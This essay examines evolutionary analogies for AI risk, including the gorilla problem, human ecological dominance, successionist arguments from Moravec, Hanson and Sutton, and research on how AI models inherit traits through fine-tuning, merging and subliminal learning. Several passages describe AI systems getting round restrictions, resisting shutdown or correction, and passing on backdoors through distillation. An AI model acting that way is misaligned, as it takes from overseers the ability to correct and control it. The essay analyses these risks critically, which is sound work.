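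Hardly anyone has ever wanted to dominate gorillas. People harm them while seeking timber, ore, farmland and meat in the places where gorillas live. Boudry has a good answer to the claim that intelligent machines will seek power, but his argument is weaker against a machine that does harm while pursuing another goal. A system that only understood things would indeed be harmless, but customers are paying for systems that act.

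### Where humans eat

Ecologists measure an organism's place in the food chain by its trophic level. Plants are at level 1, and an animal is one level above the average of what it eats:

$$T = 1 + \sum_j p_j T_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the diet that comes from food $j$, and $T_j$ is that food's level. An animal that eats only plants is at level 2. One that gets 80 percent of its diet from plants and 20 percent from plant-eaters is at $1 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 2.2$.

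Humans were never at the top of the food chain in the ecologist's sense. Bonhommeau and colleagues (2013), in *Eating up the world's food web and the human trophic level*, used national food statistics to calculate a human trophic level of 2.21 for 2009, close to that of pigs and anchovies. National figures ranged from 2.04 in Burundi, where people eat almost only plants, to 2.57 in Iceland, where they eat a lot of fish. Polar bears and killer whales can reach about 5.5.

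People's average trophic level of 2.2 doesn't reflect how dangerous they are to the animals they do hunt. *The unique ecology of human predators* (Darimont et al., 2015) found that people kill adult prey at up to 14 times the rate of other predators. They can do this because they have boats, guns and nets, and because they can live on wheat when the prey runs out, whereas a lynx that kills too many hares goes hungry. Trophic level is therefore a poor measure of power, which is a problem for Yuval Noah Harari's warning, quoted by Boudry, that "the alpha predator is likely to be AI".

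Biomass gives a better idea of human dominance. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated the carbon in each group of living things, and *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2023) later estimated live weight in more detail. The shares of total mammal mass are as follows.

| | Bar-On and colleagues | Greenspoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
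| Livestock | 60% | 58% |
| Humans | 36% | 36% |
| Wild mammals | 4% | 6% |

The two figures for wild mammals differ because the counts are uncertain, not because the populations recovered in five years. Marine mammals make up about two thirds of the wild total in the newer estimate. All wild land mammals, including elephants and deer, together weigh about 20 million tonnes, compared with 390 million for people and 630 million for livestock.

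### How people wipe out other species

Hunting has driven some species to extinction. European sailors first described Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the dugong, in 1741, and by 1768 hunters had apparently eaten the last of them. Hunters probably also played a large part in the extinction of many large animals of the last ice age. According to Bar-On and colleagues, around half of all large land mammal species died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, although researchers still debate how much of this climate caused.

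Many other species died out without anyone wanting to kill them. The Xerces blue butterfly lived on San Francisco's sand dunes and vanished in the 1940s, after the city had built over most of them. The Yangtze river dolphin, which a thorough survey failed to find in 2006, seems to have died out largely because dolphins drowned in fishing gear set for other animals. *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions* (Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi, 2019) found that species that people moved to new places contributed to about a third of recorded animal extinctions since 1500, while hunting, fishing and other harvesting contributed to just under a fifth.

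Past extinctions are a biased guide to present danger because many happened on islands where rats and cats preyed on flightless birds. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel, ranks changes in land use, mostly farming, as the largest cause of nature's decline since 1970 on land and in fresh water. Hunting and other direct exploitation rank second there, and fishing is the largest cause at sea.

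### What AI would take instead

Predation is a poor analogy for AI because predators live on the bodies of their prey, and human bodies would supply far less energy than a power station. In a study of Stone Age cannibalism, James Cole (2017) estimated that an average man's body contains about 125,000 kilocalories, or 145 kilowatt-hours. Even if all of that energy could be converted to electricity, it would run a 100-megawatt data centre for about five seconds.

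Displacement is more plausible. Data centres use electricity, land and cooling water, which people also need. Müller and colleagues expect an efficient replicator to divert shared resources like these, and according to the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this needs no further special circumstance. But the system does have to keep growing, and its needs have to overlap enough with ours. If both conditions hold, people could lose the resources they depend on even though nothing hunts them, like the butterfly in the disappearing dunes.

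AI systems could also endanger people by controlling them, even without competing with them for anything. Governments set the boundaries of gorilla reserves, and the gorillas cannot appeal. People could end up in a similar position if AI systems made decisions that nobody could review or reverse. Transpolitica gives the example of hypersonic missiles that travel four miles per second. One launched a thousand miles away would arrive in about four minutes, so armed forces are under pressure to let machines respond without waiting for human approval. They may also find such systems hard to withdraw. Cutting the power to a widely used AI system could also stop transport, food production and hospitals, so many people would object even if they agreed that something had gone wrong.

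A general could hand over the decision to a machine because he fears another general, and a hospital could do it to save money. Neither example involves a machine that wants to rule. Russell asked whether humans would keep their autonomy as well as their supremacy, so these examples are closer to his question than any contest between species is.

### Chickens, horses and pets

Chickens complicate Hinton's remark because, like cattle, they are doing extremely well by the biologist's measure. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that domestic poultry, mostly chickens, weigh about three times as much as all wild birds combined. Yet farmers slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, typically killing those raised for meat at six or seven weeks, when they could have lived for years. Because people find chickens useful, the species has high fitness but most individual chickens have short and unpleasant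 lives.

Hinton's comparison with chickens is awkward because he fears that people will no longer be needed, and chickens are needed. Horses fit his fear better. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Owners mostly stopped replacing them once they had tractors and cars. The remaining horses were less likely to spend their days hauling loads, and many of them probably had better lives than their ancestors. A population can therefore shrink while its members' welfare improves, and the reverse can also happen.

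Smith's pets are meant to have enough food and a kind owner, but they still give up a lot. In *Remarks on AI from NZ*, the novelist Neal Stephenson ranks domestic animals by how much they depend on people. He says some horses can live in the wild after jumping the fence, but a lapdog wouldn't last ten minutes. Owners also decide whether their pets breed and when to have them put down. Human pets might be comfortable, but they would be domesticated in the strict sense if their owners controlled which of them had children.

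Boudry asks why AI would want to keep pets for amusement. This objection works better against Smith than against Russell, because the gorilla problem requires only that a powerful system act, while the pets version also requires it to have a particular kind of affection. People enjoy the company of rabbits and feel protective towards small, soft animals, presumably because we evolved to look after babies, and greater intelligence doesn't produce either feeling. Developers might be able to train something like this affection into AI, and they already train models to be warm towards users. But then the good outcome would come from the training, and the comparison with pets would add nothing to the case for it.

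Smith partly concedes this when he compares the question to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. Humans turned out to have no policy on ants, and they have left most anthills alone but built car parks over some.

### A virus that manipulates mammals

Intelligence doesn't always determine who exploits whom. The rabies virus has five genes and no brain. It enters through a bite, travels along the nerves to the brain and may make the infected animal aggressive. It multiplies in the salivary glands, and the animal often has trouble swallowing, so saliva full of virus collects in its mouth just as it becomes likely to bite. The World Health Organization estimates that rabies kills about 59,000 people a year.

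Müller and colleagues use the virus to argue that AI could become dangerous long before it outsmarts anyone. If they are right, the second step of the inference sets too high a threshold for danger, and people who watch for AI to overtake humans may be watching for the wrong sign.

The fact that a virus can exploit a mammal gives little reason to hope that humans could hold their own against a cleverer machine, because humans have almost none of the virus's advantages. The virus reproduces within hours and in enormous numbers, and natural selection has had a very long time to produce a way into the mammal brain. People can't evolve a comparable trick to use on AI, so they would have to think of one, and the AI would be better at thinking than they are.

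Intelligence also eventually helped humans control rabies, although the virus still manipulates its hosts. Louis Pasteur first treated a person with a rabies vaccine in 1885, and rich countries have since chosen to pay for vaccinating dogs and eliminated the disease in them. Rabies now kills mostly where people can't afford to do the same.

### Humans design the newcomer

Gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) points out that the human lineage arose "by pure chance", whereas people are developing AI on purpose. This is the biggest difference between the two cases in the gorilla problem, and Boudry relies on it when he proposes giving AI systems only conditional, time-limited goals and an explicit rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the system's reward to zero.

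Transpolitica replies that a system may get round a restriction, as the coffee robot did by locking the door. A system with a cap on its memory might find a more compact way to store data. Designers can also verify that software meets its specification and still find that the specification overlooked something. Transpolitica also cites Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which showed that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This argument is less convincing because engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they wrote with proof in mind.

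The more serious difficulty for Boudry is that large neural networks are not such programs. Stating the rule "Never resist shutdown" does not ensure that training has produced that tendency in a network.

Even so, people have partial control over the character of AI, which is far more than gorillas had over that of humans. People can decide not to build a model, or they can build it and then test it, retrain it or decide not to release it. These options are most valuable before a system becomes more capable than the people overseeing it, because after that the system may be able to prevent corrections. Russell's comparison is a reason to use the options early, but it can't be used to predict whether they will work, since no earlier species has had them.

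## AI as a new branch of the tree of life

Russell compares people to gorillas, which have to live alongside a more intelligent cousin. Other writers think parents are the better comparison. In their view, AI grows out of humanity, and fearing it as a rival is like fearing a child who will one day be stronger than you. These writers, sometimes called successionists, tend to treat three claims as one: that AI descends from us, that it will replace us, and that this replacement would be acceptable or even good.

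Claims of descent, replacement and improvement each need their own argument, as the history of the dinosaurs shows. Birds descend from dinosaurs, but mammals, which do not, replaced dinosaurs as the dominant large land animals after an asteroid struck 66 million years ago. We can't infer from either fact whether the change was for the better.

### Moravec's children of the mind

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the idea famous in 1988. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* *Mind Children*, he expects robots to learn to maintain, build and improve themselves without people, at which point "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He calls this a genetic takeover, a term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first things on earth to evolve were clay crystals. In his account, organic molecules grew up around the crystals and later no longer depended on them.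 Nobody has confirmed this, but Moravec has the same pattern in mind for culture, which would take over from our bodies as the organic molecules took over from the clay.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) says that humans have two forms of heredity: DNA, and culture, which passes from mind to mind through example, language and books. He says culture is already by far the larger part of us, measured by information. This is right as a count of bits. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes, while a library of a million books might take up 500,000 megabytes. But the count doesn't show which part of us matters more, just as a telephone directory doesn't matter more than a love letter because it contains more information. Moravec sees an intelligent robot as culture that no longer needs a body like ours, and so as a child of our minds.

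Moravec is less consistent about what happens to humans. In 1988 he wrote of a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change". In 1991 he described people living on Earth as if on a nature preserve, which machines in space would pay for. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes the arrangement in detail. Human voters tax the automated companies to pay everyone a pension, and the companies have the law built into their software. Anyone who wants to become a machine has to renounce human legal status and leave the planet. In 1995, according to Elon University's summary of an interview in Wired, he expected machines to eliminate humans gently and remember them kindly.

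### A successor we make ourselves

In *Artificial Life*, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) list eight properties of living things, including reproduction, metabolism and the ability to evolve, and check computer viruses against the list. A computer virus copies itself, stores a description of itself and uses its host's electricity much as a biological virus uses a cell's metabolism. But it is poor at evolving, because random changes to its code nearly always break it. Farmer and Belin conclude that life comes in degrees, and they expect artificial organisms that are alive by any reasonable definition within fifty to a hundred years.

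They say this may make us "the first species to create its own successor". They warn that the successor may be cold and malevolent if people do the job badly. They especially fear self-reproducing war machines, which people might be unable to dismantle after changing their minds. But they also think that shunning artificial life without deeper thought reflects "a shallow anthropocentrism". A columnist in the Los Angeles Times (1990) responded by accepting the label "shallow anthropocentrist".

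In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants". He defines a person's genes as whatever in that person codes for their behaviour and that of their descendants, and by this definition most human genes are cultural. Developers give AI systems traits such as humour, friendship and respect for law so that people can work with them, and Hanson expects those systems to pass the traits on to the systems they build. He thinks people fear AI because evolution gave them an instinct to fear strange and powerful competitors, and that turning this instinct on their own descendants would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

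Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), is more interested in replacement. He gave a four-step argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
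4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". That covers very different outcomes, because augmented humans are still people of a kind. The first step of his argument is also too weak to support the conclusion. Countries have restricted technologies without a world government, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those chemicals had affordable substitutes, though, and a ban on superintelligence would have to last indefinitely. A ban with a 5 percent chance of collapsing in each decade would have a 79 percent chance of collapsing within 300 years. Sutton may well be right that succession happens eventually, but 300 years is a long time to work on what the successor will be like, and he agrees that some outcomes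 would be much worse than others.

He disagrees with Hanson about descent. He told Patel that "it's our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as something alien and be horrified. If Hanson is right that AIs are literally our descendants, then whether they are our offspring is not up to us.

### What AI inherits

AI inherits no human DNA, but a language model takes a great deal from human writing, including vocabulary, grammar, facts, ways of arguing and joking, and habits such as apologising. Hanson lists awe, love, art, democracy and liberty among the things AIs will carry forward. Human writing is also full of fraud, cruelty and war propaganda, so which of these traits a model displays depends heavily on what its developers encourage.

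This is a real kind of descent, like the way French descends from Latin, or a school of painters from its founder. It is also very uneven. A child has two parents who contribute about equally, whereas a model draws on millions of writers, and people whose language has little written text contribute almost nothing. Hanson's phrase "our descendants" therefore applies to some people much better than others. Researchers have also started to measure family trees of AI models, but these trace descent from one model to another, not from people.

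Adoptive parents pass on language, manners and beliefs without passing on genes, and the child is still theirs. This seems to support the successionists, but an adopted child already has the capacity for affection, fear and boredom, because any two humans share about 99.9 percent of their DNA sequence. Adoption therefore doesn't show that culture could make a child out of something with no human biology. A model trained on love letters can write a good one, but whether anything in it corresponds to love is a separate question. Similarly, a model trained on crime novels has not necessarily acquired a wish to murder.

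AI may also inherit less from people over time. Sutton reminded Patel that AlphaZero, which beat its champion predecessor AlphaGo at the game of Go, improved on it by using no human knowledge and learning from experience. People gave AlphaZero the rules, but it didn't start from records of human games, as AlphaGo had. In *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, Sutton (2025) expects AI in general to shift from learning on human data to learning through its own interactions. If he is right, future systems will be less the children of our minds than today's chatbots are.

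Hanson could point out that ordinary descent also dilutes inheritance. A descendant ten generations on gets, on average, about 0.1 percent of their DNA from you, and quite possibly none. But the rest comes from other humans, whereas when a human trait fades from an AI lineage, another human trait may not replace it.

### A tree mistaken for a ladder

Biologists draw the tree of life by genetic descent, so AI isn't on it, just as beaver dams aren't. Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could mark a "Life 2.0", with new units of evolution made of new material. Such AI would form a second tree, connected to ours only through culture.

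Many popular statements about AI as the next stage of life depend on picturing evolution as a ladder, with each rung higher than the last, instead of a tree. The clearest case is Moravec's forecast that robots would have the brainpower of reptiles in 2000–2010, of mammals in the next decade, of primates in the one after and of humans by 2040. But today's reptiles are cousins of mammals, just as gorillas are cousins of humans, and not an earlier stage that mammals passed through. AI hasn't followed this sequence either, since language models were writing passable essays before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen. Moravec claimed only a "loose parallel", and he had himself noticed that computers of his day played chess at grandmaster level while robots could barely pick up the pieces.

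Farmer and Belin take their version from the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who thought that everything from stars to societies develops from sameness towards organised variety. They write of nature's "inexorable tendency" to organise itself, but admit that no good general theory of it exists. Sutton told Patel that the universe has had four great stages: dust, stars, life and now designed things. Stars still existed after life appeared, so accepting these stages gives no reason to think that a new one ends the last. Sutton also says that design differs from replication because we understand what we design. Today's models don't meet that standard, because developers produce them by gradient descent and can copy them perfectly but understand them rather poorly.

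The most complex organisms have become more complex over time, which can make evolution look like a ladder. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained this trend without any drive towards complexity. He compared it to a drunk staggering at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunk always ends up in the gutter, because the wall stops him from going far the other way. Life similarly began near the minimum complexity that a living thing can have, so lineages changing at random had far more room to become more complex than to become simpler. The great majority of organisms stayed near that minimum, as bacteria, and some lineages became simpler again, such as tapeworms, whose ancestors had guts.

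More than 99 percent of all species that ever lived are extinct, and most of them left no descendant species. This weakens Farmer and Belin's argument that, because no species has lasted forever, it would be natural for humans to give way to a successor. The argument also doesn't show that our end is near, since a mammal species typically lasts roughly a million years and ours is about 300,000 years old. Even if our extinction is inevitable, that doesn't make it acceptable to cause it, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't make it acceptable to kill someone.

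Our own part of the tree is bushy too. In the last 100,000 years, *Homo sapiens* shared the planet with Neanderthals, Denisovans and at least two small-bodied human species on islands in Southeast Asia, all now extinct. Neanderthals were mostly our cousins. The two lines separated over half a million years ago and later interbred, so people whose ancestors lived outside Africa now get around 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. Sutton, trying out a comparison in conversation with Patel, spoke of Neanderthals who "give rise to Homo sapiens", which treats evolution as a ladder.

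This makes Neanderthals a small part of our ancestry, and their case shows a problem with measuring survival by what gets passed on. Two percent of the DNA of six billion people adds up to the equivalent of 120 million Neanderthal genomes, far more than existed when Neanderthals numbered in the tens of thousands. By that measure they are doing better than ever, even though they are extinct. Human culture could likewise be a great success inside AI systems even if there were no humans left.

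### From descent to value

Hanson's argument requires that natural selection favour AI descendants and that this matter to us, but it doesn't require evolution to be a ladder of progress. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, the study of how ideas spread and change, accuses him of missing the basic distinction between DNA and culture. The distinction does matter here, because selection can favour opposite things in each. The Shakers, an American religious movement, gave up sex and grew to several thousand members by converting adults and taking in orphans. The idea of celibacy spread for a while even as it ended its holders' family lines. The instinct to favour one's children evolved because it spread DNA, and an AI system that replaced those children would carry none of that DNA.

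Hanson's comparison in Quillette has the same problem. He imagines someone who wants to stop people from leaving earth because their descendants in space might one day outnumber and kill the people on earth. He calls this a mistake, since nobody is on either side yet and the people in space would be our descendants too. But he allows in brackets that hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than others', and every human parent is in that position with AI.

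Even if selection did favour AI, that wouldn't show that we should. G. E. Moore argued against Spencer's followers in 1903 that showing something is more evolved doesn't show that it is better. Hanson writes that natural selection "just does not approve" of preferring your own generation to later ones, but the same could be said of contraception, which people use without feeling they have made an error. This objection doesn't affect Hanson's more modest argument that if someone's only reason to oppose AI is an instinctive dread of strangers, learning where the dread comes from should make them trust it less. But most people who worry about AI have other reasons, such as wanting their grandchildren to live. Those grandchildren are descendants too, so even a duty to favour descendants wouldn't require us to favour the artificial ones.

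In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom describes two bleak possible outcomes of unchecked competition among digital minds. In one, minds contract out more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because that is efficient, until the economy is full of sophisticated activity but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, fun dies out. Humour, art, dancing and games may have evolved partly as ways of showing off to mates and allies, and if minds can prove their abilities with less effort, say through an audit, those that still play will be at a disadvantage. Even a small disadvantage would matter. If playful minds leave 10 percent fewer copies than joyless ones each generation, they fall from 99 percent of the population to under 1 percent in 88 generations.

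Bostrom's remedy is global coordination to restrain the competition. Sutton's argument starts from the claim that no body exists that could do this. He uses the claim to argue that succession can't be stopped, but it would also leave no one to keep succession from going the way Bostrom describes.

Successionists have replies. Moravec expects Darwinian selection to remain "the final arbiter" among the machines, and thinks decency will do well under it because beings that live for ages and can remember billions of acquaintances will prefer to deal with the trustworthy. That gives machines a reason to keep their word to one another, but less reason to care about humans who have nothing to trade. He also expects slow entities to be eaten, and says this may be the routine fate of people who leave earth too late. Others would accept only some successors. *Humanity Never Had Control in the First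 Place*, Daniel Faggella's interview with Sutton, is part of a series on what would make a successor worthy, a question which implies that descent alone isn't enough.

Another reply is that values change between human generations anyway. A medieval bishop would find much of modern life appalling, and hardly anyone wishes he had been able to prevent it. Hanson describes demands for totally aligned AI as demands for eternal enslavement or mind control. A reader commenting on *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion* answers that human generations don't typically have both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Our approval of how things turned out is also weak evidence that they turned out well, since any successor, including a terrible one, would presumably approve of itself. Somebody also has to give an AI system its first values. A developer who trains it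 to be honest controls its mind no more than one who trains it to maximise sales, and Hanson's hope that AIs will inherit love and liberty depends on developers training them to have those values.

Patel put a version of this to Sutton, saying that Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to hear that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton replied that humanity's record is not very good, that most people have never had much control over events, and that those who dislike the present should be more open to change. Patel answered that Russians in the 1900s had good reason to want change but would still have been wise to ask what kind of change they would get. He suggested treating AI as parents treat their children, trying seriously to make them honest and unwilling to do harm, but not planning their careers.

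Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he did set one condition, that change should be voluntary. This is a good condition, but it is hard to combine with the first step of his argument. If nobody can stop succession, then refusing it would have no effect.

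## Do AI models reproduce and inherit as organisms do?

Hanson calls AI systems our descendants, and Hendrycks expects selection among AI lineages to work against us. Both claims depend on AI models resembling their predecessors, and Hendrycks's also depends on some models leaving more copies than others. Today's models vary, inherit traits and differ in success, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But they meet them in ways that few organisms do, and this affects how far conclusions about lions and bacteria apply to AI.

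### Where variation comes from

When organisms reproduce, the copying itself creates differences. A human child has roughly 70 mutations that neither parent had, out of about six billion letters of DNA. A copy of a model's weights normally has no errors, because the computer can compare short fingerprints of the original file and the copy, and copy the file again if they differ. Running copies of a model are therefore more alike than identical twins, who usually differ by a few mutations.

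Running copies of a model receive different instructions, and some keep notes on their users. These differences usually disappear when someone shuts the copy down, much as a blacksmith's muscles die with the blacksmith. The saved weights are like an animal's egg and sperm cells, and the running copies are like its body. Changes acquired during use can be passed on much more easily in AI, though, because a developer can save an agent's notes for its successors or train the next model on the conversations.

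Models would not evolve if people only copied them. Variation mostly comes from people changing a copy on purpose, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. People also quantise models, rounding the weights so that the file fits on a cheaper computer. A weight stored in 16 bits can take up to 65,536 values, while one stored in 4 bits can take only 16. Quantising resembles a crude copying error, except that it is deliberate, and the rounded model often works nearly as well as the original.

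Thomas Ray, the ecologist who built the simulated world Tierra, called ordinary machine code "brittle" in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) because almost any random change to a program stops it from working. Neural networks tolerate small changes much better, so they are more promising material for evolution than the computer viruses that Farmer and Belin examined.

Mutations arise whether or not they would help the organism, whereas a developer who wants a model to answer medical questions trains it on medical questions. Such targeted training can transform AI models even when selection among them is weak.

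### Family trees of two million models

Many developers publish their models on the platform Hugging Face and record which earlier model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the platform. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of these are direct children, but only two of the eighteen have children of their own. So reproductive success is very uneven, if publishing a derivative counts as reproduction.

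Laufer and colleagues measured heredity by treating each model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata is a short record of details such as the model's task, licence and languages. They compared the terms in pairs of records, giving rare terms more weight, and found that related models were more alike than models picked at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

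If mutations were random, a model would resemble its parent more than its siblings. Suppose each child differs from its parent in a random 10 percent of traits. Each child then shares 90 percent of its traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81 percent ($0.9 \times 0.9$), because a trait usually matches only if it changed in neither of them. If every developer instead changes the same 10 percent in the same way, each child still shares 90 percent with the parent, but the siblings are identical. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations in AI families are fast and directed.

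Derivatives had a different licence from their parent in 15 percent of about 320,000 cases, and most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Derivatives also supported fewer languages than their parents and drifted towards English. A parent's model card, the page that describes a model and its risks, was on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30 percent of derivatives had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

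Those automatic cards may be a more mundane reason for the likeness between siblings. If two developers use the same training software and it fills in the same form for both, their records will match even if the models themselves differ. Laufer and colleagues compared labels, not weights or behaviour, and a model's licence is not really a trait in the way a moth's colour is. Their data are good evidence of which models people built from which, but much weaker evidence of what the models inherited.

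### Working out ancestry from outputs

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, looked at behaviour instead. Geneticists can estimate how closely two populations are related from how often each variant of a gene, called an allele, occurs in each. Yax and colleagues treat the opening of a text as a gene and the way a model continues it as an allele. They cut off solutions to maths and coding problems partway through, had each model continue them many times, and compared the first four characters of the answers when models divide words differently. The similarity of two models is

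$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)^2 \;\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a|g)^2}}$$

where $P_1(a|g)$ is how often the first model continues text $g$ with $a$. Suppose there is only one text, which the first model continues with "the" 75 percent of the time and "a" 25 percent of the time, while the second model does the reverse. Then $S = 0.375/0.625 = 0.6$. Two models that always behave alike score 1, and two that never give the same continuation score 0. The distance between two models is $-\log S$, and a standard algorithm from genetics turns the distances into a tree.

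Yax and colleagues found that 128 texts with 32 continuations each gave a good balance of accuracy and cost. They applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and it mostly grouped them into their known families. For five models descended from models made by the French company Mistral, whose ancestry was public, the method reconstructed the tree's shape correctly. The distances also helped predict how well models would score on standard tests. Since the method needs only a model's outputs, an outsider could use it to check a company's account of where a closed model came from.

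But similar models aren't necessarily closely related. Dolphins look like sharks because both swim fast, and two models may write alike because their developers trained them on the same web pages. The algorithm also always draws a tree, even if the real history wasn't tree-shaped.

### Merging, distillation and bacteria

A model's ancestry is more complicated when it has more than one parent. In the simplest kind of merging, a developer averages the corresponding weights of two models, so that 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.4. This generally works only if the models have the same architecture, and it works best if they descend from the same original. Laufer and colleagues liken merging to sexual reproduction with two or more parents. They found merged models considerably rarer than other derivatives and excluded them when measuring family resemblance, partly because families that include merges no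 longer form trees.

Averaging blends the parent models' weights, whereas a child gets each gene copy whole from one parent or the other, so a rare gene can pass through many generations undiluted. Darwin didn't know that genes were inherited this way, and in 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that if parents' traits blended, a useful new trait would soon be diluted away. Averaging weights does cause this kind of dilution. If models merged in random pairs, the variance of each weight would halve in every round, leaving about a thousandth of it after ten. Developers keep adding variation by training new models, and some merging methods preserve more of what each parent learned. Still, a population that reproduced mainly by averaging would have less variation for natural selection to act on.

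Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can link models that have no common ancestor. The closest parallel is among bacteria, which can take up loose DNA, receive it from viruses, or get it through contact with another bacterium, often as a small ring called a plasmid. A species can therefore acquire a gene for antibiotic resistance that evolved elsewhere. Biologists draw the history of many bacterial genes as a web because of these transfers, though they can still trace the main lines of descent from genes that seldom move. AI models similarly inherit in both ways, since fine-tuned models descend from a parent's weights and distillation can carry behaviour from one family to another.

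A bacterium receives the gene itself, while a student model learns its own weights from examples of behaviour. The student's version of a trait may be less exact, but in both cases the trait can outlive the lineage in which it arose. If a developer abandons a lineage after a failed safety test, the trait that caused the failure may survive in other models that learned from that lineage's outputs.

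### Traits that pass through number sequences

A student can also pick up traits that nobody would expect to find in the teacher's outputs. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
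2. They discard any answer that contains anything besides correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes replies along the lines of "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared origin. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, whatever makes the teacher favour cats also slightly alters which numbers it writes. Training the student to write those numbers then moves its weights towards the teacher's, so it comes to favour cats too. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the transfer disappears if researchers mask the few places where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026)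 traces the trait to a steering vector, a fixed pattern that researchers can add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Traits that researchers couldn't produce this way, such as a fondness for raccoons or giraffes, didn't pass to the student. These patterns are partly specific to each model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and not when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when the conversation didn't begin with the same standard instructions as in training. One model named wolves in about 9 percent of its answers before training and 50 percent afterwards, but in only 13 percent when the researchers removed those instructions.

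Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they trained all the weights, so the add-on isn't essential. They also used small language models called Pythia to test the role of shared origin. They counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than any of the control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

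| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

So shared origin isn't necessary, but it made the effect much stronger. Similarly, bacteria splice foreign DNA into their chromosomes more easily when it closely matches their own. The signal can also be simple. When Tang and colleagues replaced the biased teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number occurred, these still produced 40 to 92 percent of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, another family of models.

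Coming from the same model mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from text the teacher wrote. Pairs from the same model then had no consistent advantage, and in 13 of 30 pairings, a teacher from a different model passed on more than a teacher from the student's own model did. The teacher's probabilities cover animal names even in passages that mention no animals. In one version of the experiment, transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left those names out of the training signal.

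Nearly all of this evidence concerns preferences for animals in small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the students' command of language. Other results suggest that the effect is broader. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training text covers a wide range of subjects, as ordinary training text does. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for a behaviour, can also transfer. One student reached 59.8 percent accuracy at counting letters after training on unrelated data, while the best steering vector raised accuracy only from 27.3 to 48.8 percent.

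Dog breeders have a comparable problem with recessive diseases, which healthy parents can pass to their puppies, but breeders can at least test for some of the genes responsible. A developer who reads a million number sequences and finds nothing wrong may still pass on an unintended trait by training a model on them.

### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Inherited variation leads to natural selection only if some variants leave more copies than others, and it matters a great deal what causes the difference. In Tierra, Ray started with an 80-instruction program that could copy itself, in a block of memory with room for about 750 such programs. The programs competed for space and processor time, and occasional errors altered them. Random changes usually break ordinary code, so Ray designed a language with exactly 32 instructions, each stored in five bits. Changing any bit therefore produced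 another valid instruction.

Ray set no task and gave no scores, but the programs "kept coming up with ways to exploit each other," he told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine. Some shorter programs appeared that had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. These parasites could multiply fast because they were short. Some of their hosts became immune, and other programs began to steal processor time from the parasites. Later, groups of programs appeared that could reproduce only by cooperating, followed by cheats that exploited the groups.

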